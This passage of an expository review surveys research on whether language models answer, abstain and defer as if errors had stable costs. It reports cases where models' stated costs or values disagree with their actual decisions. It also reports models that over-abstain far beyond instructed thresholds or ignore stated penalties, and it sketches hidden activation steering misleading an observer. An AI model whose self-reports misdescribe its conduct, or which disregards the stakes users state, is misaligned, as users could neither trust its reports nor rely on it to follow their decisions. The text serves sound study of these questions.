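The prompts also describe deferring differently. The prompt that asks for costs calls it "deferring to further testing", which takes time and money. The prompt that asks for a decision only asks whether the model can make one. Without contradicting itself, a model could treat further tests as expensive and still say that it can't tell whether a patient has diabetes.

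The study gives good evidence that GPT-5 Minimal and DeepSeek-R1 don't decide according to the costs they recommend, but weaker evidence about whether they could describe the costs they do apply, because nobody asked them to.

### Errors in the probabilities

The fitted costs depend on the probabilities the models reported, so Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in those probabilities could explain the results. Adding random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical fitted cost ratio by at most 2.5%. Asking the models for each probability five times and using the average changed it by less than 2%.

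They also asked for the probabilities with a prompt that stated the cost of each error. The fitted ratios were mostly similar, but Llama's typical ratio of missed illness to false alarm shifted by about 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for the other three models. With costs in the prompt, the stated probabilities also became a less complete summary of what three of the four models used to decide. If a stated probability captures all the information about a patient that a model uses to decide, learning whether the patient was really ill shouldn't further help us predict the model's decision. Learning this helped more when the prompt had mentioned costs, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

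These checks make random error an unlikely explanation. They are less informative about a model that consistently states probabilities higher or lower than those it acts on. The stability is also weaker evidence when a model nearly always defers, because its decisions then hardly depend on the probabilities, and changing them slightly has little effect on the fit.

### Telling a model which costs to use

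If a model's own costs are hard to learn, a user might prefer to set them. Yamin and colleagues put a set of costs in the prompt, collected new decisions and fitted the costs again. They measured progress towards the specified ratio on a logarithmic scale. If a model's decisions imply a ratio of 2 and the prompt specifies 8, reaching 4 is halfway and reaching 16 overshoots by half the distance.

The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 High's ratios were the most likely to change by within 20% of the requested amount. GPT-5 Minimal's tended to change too little and Llama's too much, while DeepSeek-R1's were the most likely to move in the wrong direction. Ratios moved in the wrong direction more often for the cost of a missed illness than for the cost of deferring. So a user who writes "a missed illness is eight times as bad as a false alarm"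 can't assume the model will act on a ratio of 8.

The fitted costs did help predict how much a prompt would improve decisions. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much the total cost of a model's decisions would fall if it kept its probabilities and adopted the requested costs exactly. Across models, tasks and requested costs, this prediction correlated with the actual fall at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs fitted after the prompt. The higher correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because those costs were fitted to the same decisions whose effect they are meant to predict. The 0.56 correlation avoids this problem and suggests that the fitted costs capture something real about how the models decide.

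In one version of the decision prompt, Yamin and colleagues included the probability that the model had given in a separate conversation. This should make no difference to someone who already holds that credence and has fixed costs. But the models deferred less, and the fitted cost of deferring rose. With these new costs, GPT-5 High's decisions matched the calculation in every case, up from 74.6% when the prompt left out the probability.

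Another version supplied a probability estimated from the patient data. If this changed only a model's beliefs, putting the better probabilities into the decision rule with the old costs would predict the improvement. The correlation between these predictions and the actual improvements was −0.26. It was 0.75 when the costs were fitted to the new decisions.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the probability changed the models' effective preferences as well as their information. But the models may not have used a probability at all until the prompt gave them one. A model asked whether it "can" decide may answer no because the description seems incomplete, then yes once it has a number that seems enough to decide. Under either explanation, the decisions don't reveal a single cost that a self-report could match. The higher cost of deferring is also closer to what the two GPT-5 models had reported,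 so those reports might describe decisions with an explicit probability better than decisions without one.

### Why reports and decisions may differ

In these experiments, a model makes its decisions in separate conversations, so it has no record of them when it reports its costs. It can use only the current prompt and what it learned in training. Many people in its training text say that missing a disease is far worse than raising a false alarm, and the model may repeat this view however it decides about patients. Its decisions may depend more on training that made it cautious about medical questions. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people also explain their choices with general theories like this one, but people can remember some of their choices.

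Asking both questions in one conversation would probably make the answers agree more. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) recommends a fresh session for each prompt because a model often favors answers consistent with what it has already said. The closer agreement would not show self-knowledge, because a model that can see its last ten deferrals can infer from them, as any other reader could, that it assigns a low cost to deferring.

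A better test is whether a model can describe itself more accurately than an outsider with the same information can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the results as mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

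### The gap depends on how one asks

Models' stated and revealed preferences also differ outside medicine. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models to rate their agreement with statements about the advice they give, then asked them for advice in matching situations. In one situation, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

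A rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular share of impulsive advice, so we can't tell from these two figures alone how large the gap is. But Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that the models' ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice, a comparison that doesn't require ratings and advice to share a scale. They limited this comparison to situations where people disagreed about what to do, so that a model wouldn't look inconsistent merely because one option was clearly better.

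Some apparent contradictions come from asking a model about two different things. Gu and colleagues asked models whether people value looks over money in a partner, then told them to imagine being Peter and choose between two women. A model can think that most people value looks more and still have Peter choose the richer woman. Their other examples are closer to a real conflict. They asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then whether a self-driving car should swerve to save five pedestrians if it would hit one person, and if it would hit two. They found that small changes of this kind often reversed a model's choice.

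In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed how much the measured gap between a model's stated and revealed rankings of values depends on the answers it may give. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time. These comparisons gave each model's stated ranking, and its choices in 3,000 dilemmas gave its revealed ranking. They then varied whether the model had to pick a side or could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

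| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick | Must pick | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | Must pick | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

Staying neutral helps in the second row because the stated ranking then rests only on comparisons where the model has a clear preference. In the third row, many models stayed neutral in so many dilemmas that few choices were left to rank, so the low correlation there doesn't show that the models acted against their stated values.

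The diagnosis study used the one combination missing from this table. Each model had to state three exact costs and could not answer that they depend on the patient or that it had no view, but it could defer when making decisions. Mahajan and colleagues' results suggest that the stated costs might agree better with the decisions if models could decline to state a cost and had to choose a diagnosis. However, the cost of deferring can't be inferred from forced diagnoses.

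Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. A few models' choices then followed the ranking more closely, but many models' choices, including those of all the Claude models, moved further from it. A model may be unable to apply its stated priorities to a particular case.

Most of these choices had no consequences for anyone. In the diagnosis study, for example, no real patient depended on the answer. We don't know whether imaginary stakes make models bolder, as they can make people. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead has 20 models choose between tasks they then have to perform, and finds that the models have similar preferences.

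### Models that can describe what they learned

Some experiments have had more favourable results. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risk-seeking decisions that never used the term "risk-seeking". When asked how they choose between lotteries, the models called themselves risk-seeking, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report the numerical weights behind their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as picking flats for Macbeth. Each character weighed five features, such as ceiling height, with random weights from −100 to 100. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense because they were random,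 so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

Afterwards, Plunkett and colleagues inferred the weights behind the models' new choices and asked the models in separate conversations how they weighed each feature. The correlation between reported and inferred weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The best figure the researchers cite for people is about 0.80.

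A model's reported cost ratios can correlate perfectly with the ratios its decisions imply and still be too high or too low, which is the kind of error that matters for costs. For example, if its decisions imply ratios of 1, 2 and 4 in three tasks and it reports 10, 20 and 40, every report is ten times too high. The models in the diagnosis study could have had this problem, since their reports erred in a consistent direction.

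The source of the accurate reports is also unclear. Training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking, so it could report this accurately without observing anything about its decisions. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this may explain their results. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue more generally in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that nobody has yet shown that models monitor their own internal states. In one type of experiment they re-examined, simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models supposedly reading their own states.

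A user who wants to predict a model's decisions may not care whether an accurate report comes from monitoring or from a stored description, but the difference matters when the model's behaviour changes. For example, if supplying a probability raises a model's cost of deferring, a stored description of its usual costs will be out of date.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) shows that a model can follow a preference before it can report it accurately. This follow-up repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of several sizes and tested them at intervals during training. Early in training, one version of the largest model made choices that correlated at 0.82 with the trained weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.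 The smaller models learned to choose almost as well but not to report accurately, and two gave reports that correlated negatively with their own choices.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if training stores it early enough in the network. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the layers that put a preference into words can't use information stored in later layers. In line with this, the 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers instead of all 40.

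### Preferences nobody put there

These experiments show that a model can sometimes describe a preference that researchers deliberately trained into it. But the costs in the diagnosis study arose from the models' ordinary training, and nobody knows what they are, so a model's report of them can only be checked against an uncertain estimate from its decisions.

Plunkett and colleagues have some evidence about such default preferences. They asked their models to choose for 100 new characters, for example which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, and then to report the weights they had used. The correlations were 0.46 and 0.40, and they rose to 0.71 and 0.70 after training on accurate reports about the original characters. But the models could have used common sense. If most people would expect Valjean to want cheap cereal, a model can choose it and report that price matters without using any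 information about itself. Atkinson and colleagues offer the same explanation for why all but the smallest of their models gave better-than-chance reports even before training.

Common sense would also help a model accurately report its cost of a missed illness, so an accurate report would not by itself show self-knowledge. One could check whether GPT-5's reported costs predict GPT-5's decisions better than DeepSeek-R1's reported costs do. If they don't, asking GPT-5 about itself is no better than asking another model what a sensible doctor would say. Yamin and colleagues could make this comparison with their existing data, since all four models reported costs for the same four tasks.

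## Do language models answer and abstain as if errors had a stable cost?

A model with a stable cost of error would abstain more often when its credence in an answer is lower, and it would abstain below about the same credence however the prompt is worded. If a user told it what errors cost, it would move that threshold to match. In experiments published in 2026, most models met the first condition, but few came close to the others.

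### Confidence first, abstention later

Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in two stages. In the first stage, each model had to answer 1,000 four-option factual questions. The researchers took the token probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence and used 1,000 other questions to rescale it so that it roughly matched how often the model was right. In the second stage, they gave the models the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

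GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. It was right on 69% of those it answered, compared with 64% when it had to answer them all. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, any feature of its content or the availability of relevant knowledge.

We can turn each model's indifference point into a cost ratio with t/(1 − t):

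| Model | Abstained | Indifference point | Revealed cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 2.9 |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38.6% | 0.6 |

On these figures, GPT-4o weighs a wrong answer more than three times as heavily as a right one, while Gemma weighs a wrong answer less heavily than a right one. GPT-4o's figure is uncertain, however. The coefficients that Kumaran and colleagues report for a regression on confidence alone put its indifference point at 2.746/4.871, or about 56%, which lowers the ratio to 1.3. The 77% figure matches a regression that also includes features such as the question's content. GPT-4o may therefore have been less cautious than DeepSeek and Qwen rather than more.

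All of these ratios were obtained with a prompt that encouraged caution, so they don't show how a model behaves without such instructions. Models were told to abstain if they saw no clearly correct answer, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". This makes Gemma's low ratio more striking, because Gemma still gave many answers that were more likely wrong than right.

The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. A model that believed this should have been less sure of its answers than in the first stage. If GPT-4o took the warning to mean that one question in five had no correct option, a first-stage confidence of 0.77 would fall to 0.77 × 0.8, or about 0.62, and the cost ratio would be 1.6 instead of 3.3. The researchers had good reason to measure confidence before mentioning abstention, but the second prompt may have changed the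 confidence they had just measured.

They also measured verbal confidence by showing each model its own answer and asking it to choose one of ten descriptions, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These reports distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. Even so, adding them to a regression that already included the token-based confidence improved its predictions of abstention for all four models. If a model's decisions depend on both measures, its indifference point on either one alone only approximates its threshold.

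### Changing a model's confidence

The evidence so far is a correlation. Something else about a question might make a model both less confident and more likely to abstain. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues used *activation steering* on Gemma. They changed its activations, the numbers it computes in each layer while it processes a prompt.

The researchers first selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, Gemma gave its best answer a much higher probability than it gave abstaining, and on the other 25 the difference was small. The researchers subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a "high confidence" pattern. They then added or subtracted a small multiple of this pattern while Gemma responded to 500 other questions.

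Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% to 54% as it answered more.

This is good evidence that the pattern affects abstention, but showing that it represents confidence in an answer is harder. The researchers selected the questions partly by how likely Gemma was to abstain, so the pattern may also contain a direct inclination towards the fifth option. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into decisions. But Gemma always outputs its most probable option, so it must answer once abstaining becomes less probable than the best answer. We therefore can't tell from the 67%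 whether Gemma became surer of its answer or only less inclined to choose the fifth option.

If steering does change confidence, it could also lead an observer to badly misjudge the cost of an error. Suppose the observer measures Gemma's confidence, and someone then steers it upwards without the observer knowing. Gemma would answer 93% of the questions, including many for which its measured confidence was low, so the observer would infer that Gemma's cost of an error is low. In fact, Gemma's cost ratio would be the same as before and its credences would be higher, as when Ana is overconfident.

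### Following an instructed threshold

In the last phase of the experiment, the researchers gave each model a confidence threshold in the prompt, which they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. They instructed the model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, to answer if that estimate was above the threshold, and to choose a fifth option otherwise.

GPT-4o did abstain more as the threshold rose, but it was far more cautious than the prompt asked. At a confidence of 80%, it should have answered under any threshold below 80%. Instead, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. In the fitted model, the threshold T at which GPT-4o was indifferent depended on its confidence C as follows, with both in percentage points:

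T = 1.80 × C − 97.6.

If we solve this for C, we get the confidence that GPT-4o actually required under each instruction.

| Instructed threshold | Instructed cost ratio | Confidence GPT-4o required | Revealed cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 71% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 82% | 4.6 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 93% | 13.5 |

From the first row to the last, the instructed ratio grows 21-fold and the revealed ratio about ninefold. At thresholds above about 82%, GPT-4o would have answered no more than half the time, however confident it was. It was also too cautious at low thresholds. With four options, the most likely one has a probability of at least 25%, so a model that followed a 10% threshold would answer every question. As Moon points out, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at that threshold.

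The fifth option in this phase was to ask an oracle for advice, and the prompt described the oracle as knowing all the correct answers. Someone offered free and perfect help has good reason to take it often, even if she doesn't much mind being wrong. GPT-4o's caution and high revealed ratios may therefore reflect the value of the help rather than an aversion to errors.

The other models required less extra confidence. Kumaran and colleagues report that at 80% confidence, Gemma was indifferent between answering and abstaining when the instructed threshold was 53.5%, Qwen when it was 67%, and DeepSeek when it was 76%. These figures leave out the effect of difficulty, so they apply to questions that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 of its test runs. For a question of average difficulty, the published coefficients imply thresholds of about 62% for Gemma and 96% for DeepSeek at the same confidence.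 DeepSeek was therefore bolder than instructed on typical questions, although the published figure of 76% makes it look slightly cautious.

The models' ranking by caution also changed between phases. Gemma was by far the least cautious of the four when the prompt gave no threshold, but it was more cautious than Qwen or DeepSeek when the prompt gave one. Gemma received a reworded prompt in the last phase, which may explain some of this change. Still, if each model had its own fixed cost of error, we would expect the models that were more cautious in one phase to be more cautious in the other.

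### Stating the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues think that models learn to guess from ordinary benchmarks. If a test counts only right answers, a guess never scores worse than a blank. They propose stating in each prompt a scoring rule that gives t points for an abstention, so that the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above t. One can then compare models by how well they respond to the stated stakes.

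A model that answers a share q of the questions with accuracy A scores q(A − t) more per question than one that always abstains. For example, if t is 0.75 and a model answers 80% of the questions with 60% accuracy, it scores 0.12 less per question than if it always abstained. In a case study by Kalai and colleagues, which Moon summarises, four frontier models abstained more as t rose, but when t was 0.75 or 0.9, all of them scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

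Wang and colleagues found even less response in a test called RiskEval, published in January 2026. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with the penalties described earlier, from 0.1 to 100 for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields).

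The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so a rise in confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

GPT-5 nano's average stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was about 0.5. Answering at that confidence implies a cost ratio of at most 1, but the prompts in question set it at 10 or more. Other models gave confidences near 1. Qwen3-Next Thinking averaged 0.935, above the 0.91 threshold for a penalty of 10, so many of its answers at that penalty were consistent with its stated confidence. Its mistake there was overconfidence, since most of its answers were wrong.

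Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer or abstain, counting an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the correct threshold. They divided the scores by one plus the penalty to make them comparable across penalties. Always abstaining scores 0. The table shows the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with own decisions | Score with the rule applied outside |
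|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.94 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The outside rule helped all ten models, so their reported confidence contained information that their own decisions had not used. But all ten still scored below 0 and would have done better by never answering. The rule helped GPT-5 nano most, largely because the model's confidence was modest and the rule withheld nearly all of its answers. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the rule let through many high-confidence wrong answers. On the graduate-level science questions, where Gemini 3 Flash was usually right, the rule raised its average score over all penalties only from 0.37 to 0.39.

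### Naming the reply

Moon's study suggests one reason models answer so often under such rules. The prompt may describe abstention without making it an obvious response. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models, taken from three stages of their training, on short factual questions. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts stated Kalai and colleagues' rule, and others stated no rule. Moon added a line to some prompts of each kind that told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain".

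At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the stated cost ratio from 1 to 9, yet it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Even when the prompt stated no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

With 93% of questions already blank at a threshold of 0.5, abstention had little room to rise. But Moon also tested larger and different models, and some of them abstained much less at that threshold. Two of these hardly changed how often they abstained as the threshold rose, though they had plenty of room to abstain more. With the line, Mistral 7B abstained on 50%, 49% and 50% of questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and Phi-4 on 38%, 40% and 41%.

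We can estimate how much the line would change an observer's conclusions about cost. Moon calibrated the models' self-assessments against the right answers and calculated what share of the questions they would answer if they applied a threshold strictly: 46% at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Without the line, the models answered about 80% of the questions, which corresponds to a threshold below 0.5 and a cost ratio below 1. With it, they answered about 9%, which corresponds to a threshold between 0.75 and 0.9 and a ratio between 3 and 9. These estimates average over 12 models and assume that the models answered the questions they were surest of. Adding one sentence about the form of the reply therefore raised the apparent cost at least as much as we would expect from a threefold increase in the real cost.

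Moon also looked for decisions that no fixed set of beliefs could explain. If a model follows the rule and abstains on a question at a threshold of 0.5, its credence is at most 0.5, so it must also abstain at 0.9. Answering at 0.9 is a crossing like those described earlier, except that the stakes vary while the question stays the same. Without the line, the 12 models produced such reversals on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one model did so on 40%. Some of these reversals may not be failures to apply the rule, because the changed threshold might have altered what the models believed, or small differences in wording might have tipped close decisions.

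In another test, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 80%, the model should give the answer if the threshold is 0.5 and withhold it if the threshold is 0.9. Moon scored the response to such changes from 0 for no response to 1 for a perfect one, and the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two larger models did much better, Qwen3-14B with 0.46 and Phi-4 with 0.31. But when these two had to judge for themselves how likely their answers were to be right, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstentions by only about three percentage points. So a model that can compare a stated probability with a threshold may still not do so with its own uncertainty.

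The outside rule had mixed results here too. At a threshold of 0.5, it clearly beat the models' own decisions, mostly because it answered far more questions. At 0.75, there was no clear difference. The rule's performance also depended on suitable calibration questions. When Moon calibrated the self-assessments on one trivia collection and applied them to a harder one, the rule scored lower at 0.75 than always abstaining.

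### Rewards and penalties

Penalising errors and rewarding blanks can set the same threshold, as they did in Ana's two quizzes, so a model that acted on the cost ratio would respond to both. According to Moon, Zong and colleagues' I-CALM study (2026) found that models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. This seems to conflict with Moon's own result, because the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' rule is the reward for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that the two results can both be true if models respond to whether the prompt rewards abstention but not to the size of the reward. On that reading, offering a reward of any size makes abstaining look like an approved choice, much like the line that names the reply.

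### Why the studies disagree

When Kumaran and colleagues raised the threshold from 50% to 90%, GPT-4o's odds of abstaining nearly quadrupled. An increase of that size would take a model from abstaining on half the questions to abstaining on 79%. The models in the other two studies barely changed their behaviour over the same range.

Moon's models were much smaller than GPT-4o. Size probably matters, since in three model families the larger model responded more to a supplied probability. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, which are close relatives of the DeepSeek and Qwen models that did respond to Kumaran and colleagues' thresholds.

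The wording of the prompt can change how much a model responds to the threshold. When Gemma 3 27B received the prompt that had worked for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They then used the paraphrase that produced the most abstentions at that threshold. A study that used only the first prompt would have reported that Gemma does not respond to thresholds, much as Wang and colleagues reported of their models.

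The studies also differed in what the models had to work out. Kumaran and colleagues told the models what confidence to require, whereas Wang and colleagues gave a penalty and left the models to calculate the threshold. Wang and colleagues also asked for "your best answer", which a model may take as a request to answer every time. Moon's prompts stated the threshold and still had little effect, so removing the need to calculate it isn't enough.

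Abstaining on a multiple-choice question is as easy as outputting any other number on the list, while abstaining on an open question requires the model to write something quite unlike an answer. This may be why naming the reply mattered so much in Moon's study. Moon notes that Wu and colleagues also found that frontier models refused multiple-choice questions more often as the penalty rose, though not as often as they should have.

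The studies also measured confidence differently, using calibrated token probabilities, stated percentages or the model's judgement of whether its answer was true. This can't explain why abstention rose in one study and stayed flat in the others, because counting abstentions doesn't require measuring confidence. It does affect the size of any cost inferred from abstentions. Kumaran and colleagues' calibration moved GPT-4o's very high token probabilities towards the middle of the scale. If GPT-4o acts on something closer to the original probabilities, the calibration may account for part of the factor of 1.80 by which its fitted rule appears to overweight confidence.

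### Errors with unequal costs

Real questions differ in how much harm a wrong answer does. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 15,000 questions its own cost of error. Half of the questions have an answer, and the other half should be refused because they rest on a false premise or lack necessary information. To set the costs, language models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would do the most and the least harm. On 1,500 of the questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with one based on the judgements of 25 people.

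A right answer or an appropriate refusal scores 1, a wrong answer to an answerable question loses its cost L, and refusing an answerable question loses 2. From the general formula for the threshold, a model should answer such a question when its credence is at least

(L − 2)/(1 + L).

If an error costs 2, the threshold is 0, so the model should always answer. The threshold rises to 0.5 when an error costs 5 and to 0.75 when it costs 11.

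The benchmark covers 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which are newer than those in the other studies. In the main comparison, all ran without extended reasoning. The overall score ranges from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
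| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most correct answers of any model tested, but it scored slightly lower than GPT-5 because it answered more questions that it should have refused. Compared with Gemini 3.6 Flash, it did better in fields where errors matter little and lost more in fields where they matter a lot. Reasoning had a similar effect. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 77% of the answerable questions correctly instead of 61%, but refused only 63% of the unanswerable ones instead of 79%.

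Lei and colleagues compared two additions to the prompt on four models. A general hint about refusing raised every model's overall score, by 0.07 to 0.13. An instruction to consider the risk of each question before answering raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 0.14 and MiMo V2.5's by 0.10, but GPT-5.6 Luna's by only 0.01 and Qwen3.7 Plus's by less than 0.01. As in Moon's study, most of these models responded more reliably to being reminded that they could refuse than to being given a reason to.

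These results suggest that newer and more capable models don't automatically become more careful where mistakes do more harm. They don't provide a cost ratio for any model, because the main prompts didn't state the cost of an error and spotting a false premise shows comprehension rather than caution.

### Training models to follow stated costs

Training might make models follow a stated cost if prompts don't. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions, and determined whether the model should answer each one by comparing a calibrated estimate of its chance of being right with the threshold in the prompt. The training prompts either set a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 or required an answer every time.

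The model didn't learn the general rule. At a threshold of 0.5 it answered 31% of new questions, but at 0.3, where it should have answered more, it answered only 17%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, came closer, answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, with almost no reversals. But when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, this version answered 93% of questions at 0.75. Its abstention apparently depended on the form of the prompt as well as the threshold.

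*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* reports more success with a different task. Six small Gemma and Qwen models estimated the probability of an event in each of 200 cases, drawn from 20 datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and education. In a fresh conversation, the models were given the same case with the cost of each kind of error and had to choose whether to act or hold back. In one case, a university can offer support to a student who may drop out. Unneeded support costs 100 and a preventable dropout costs 1,000, so the university should act if the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

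Before training, the models often chose actions that didn't fit the probabilities they had just stated, and their probabilities shifted when the prompt mentioned costs. The researchers then trained each model on its own original probability and the action implied by that probability and the stated costs. This taught the models to use the beliefs they already had, whether or not these were accurate. Their decisions became substantially more coherent, and in many settings the improvement carried over to subjects and descriptions of the costs not included in the training.

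This task was easier in one important respect, because the model wrote down a probability alongside each decision. Some versions also worked through the expected costs before choosing. Moon's model had to answer or abstain directly, without stating how sure it was. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that models made better choices when the task had separate steps for answering, estimating confidence and comparing expected values. In the diagnosis study, GPT-5 also followed its fitted costs more closely when the prompt contained its own probability estimate.

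The researchers also replaced one or both costs in some prompts with irrelevant details. The threshold depends on both costs, so the right response to these prompts is to state a probability, name what is missing and make no decision. Models could learn this, but those that did became worse at deciding when both costs were present. Five of the six did best when one trained model checked whether the costs were complete and passed only the complete cases to another. If such a system worked perfectly, it would never need a cost of its own, so its decisions would reveal only the costs its users had stated.

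## Is the recovered number really a cost of error?

Suppose Ana answers when her credence is above two thirds and leaves a blank otherwise. Her revealed cost ratio is 2, and it may predict her next hundred decisions well even if she minds being wrong no more than she enjoys being right. She might instead dislike gambling, overweight small chances of failure, follow a habit or enjoy leaving blanks. Unmeasured beliefs could also explain her threshold, so we assume here that we know her credences. The remaining explanations predict different behaviour when the stakes or the format change, so an experimenter can test them by changing one thing at a time.

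### Attitudes to risk

Ana has $100. A right answer wins her $96 and a wrong one loses her $96. If she cared only about expected money, her threshold would be 0.5. But an extra dollar usually matters more to people who have less money. Suppose the value to her of having x dollars is √x. Her $100 is then worth √100, or 10. A right answer would raise that to √196, or 14, and a wrong one would lower it to √4, or 2. She stands to gain 4 or lose 8, so her threshold is 8/12, or 0.67, and her cost ratio is 2. This calculation includes no cost of being wrong beyond the lost money, so she would require the same chance of winning before making an even-money $96 bet at roulette.

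Two other explanations give the same threshold. Ana may be loss-averse, so that each dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar won. Or she may weigh gains and losses equally but dislike being wrong as much as losing another $96. We can tell the three explanations apart by changing the stakes.

| Amount won or lost | Ratio if extra dollars matter less | Ratio if losses count double | Ratio if being wrong costs an extra $96 |
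|---|---|---|---|
| $96 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $48 | 1.29 | 2 | 3 |
| $24 | 1.13 | 2 | 5 |
| $4 | 1.02 | 2 | 25 |

As the stakes shrink, the ratio falls towards 1, stays the same or rises. Real people may show a mixture of all three patterns. If Ana also takes pride in being right, and that pride is worth $32 to her, the ratio in the last column would level off at 96/32, or 3, as the money became negligible.

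The ratio of 2 correctly describes how Ana weighs the outcomes in the $96 quiz, whichever explanation is true. It misleads us only if we apply it elsewhere, such as to a conversation where she has no money to lose.

Another test is to offer Ana a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn, with the same payoffs as the quiz. If she bets when at least 67 of the 100 balls are red but answers questions only when her credence is above 0.8, her ratios are 2 and 4. Her general attitude to gambles could explain the ratio of 2, but something about answering questions must explain the increase to 4, and it need not be a dislike of error. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky found in 1991 that people would rather bet on their own judgment than on an equally likely chance event when they feel knowledgeable, and prefer the chance event when they don't. The experimenter should therefore include questions on topics Ana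 feels she knows and on topics she feels she doesn't.

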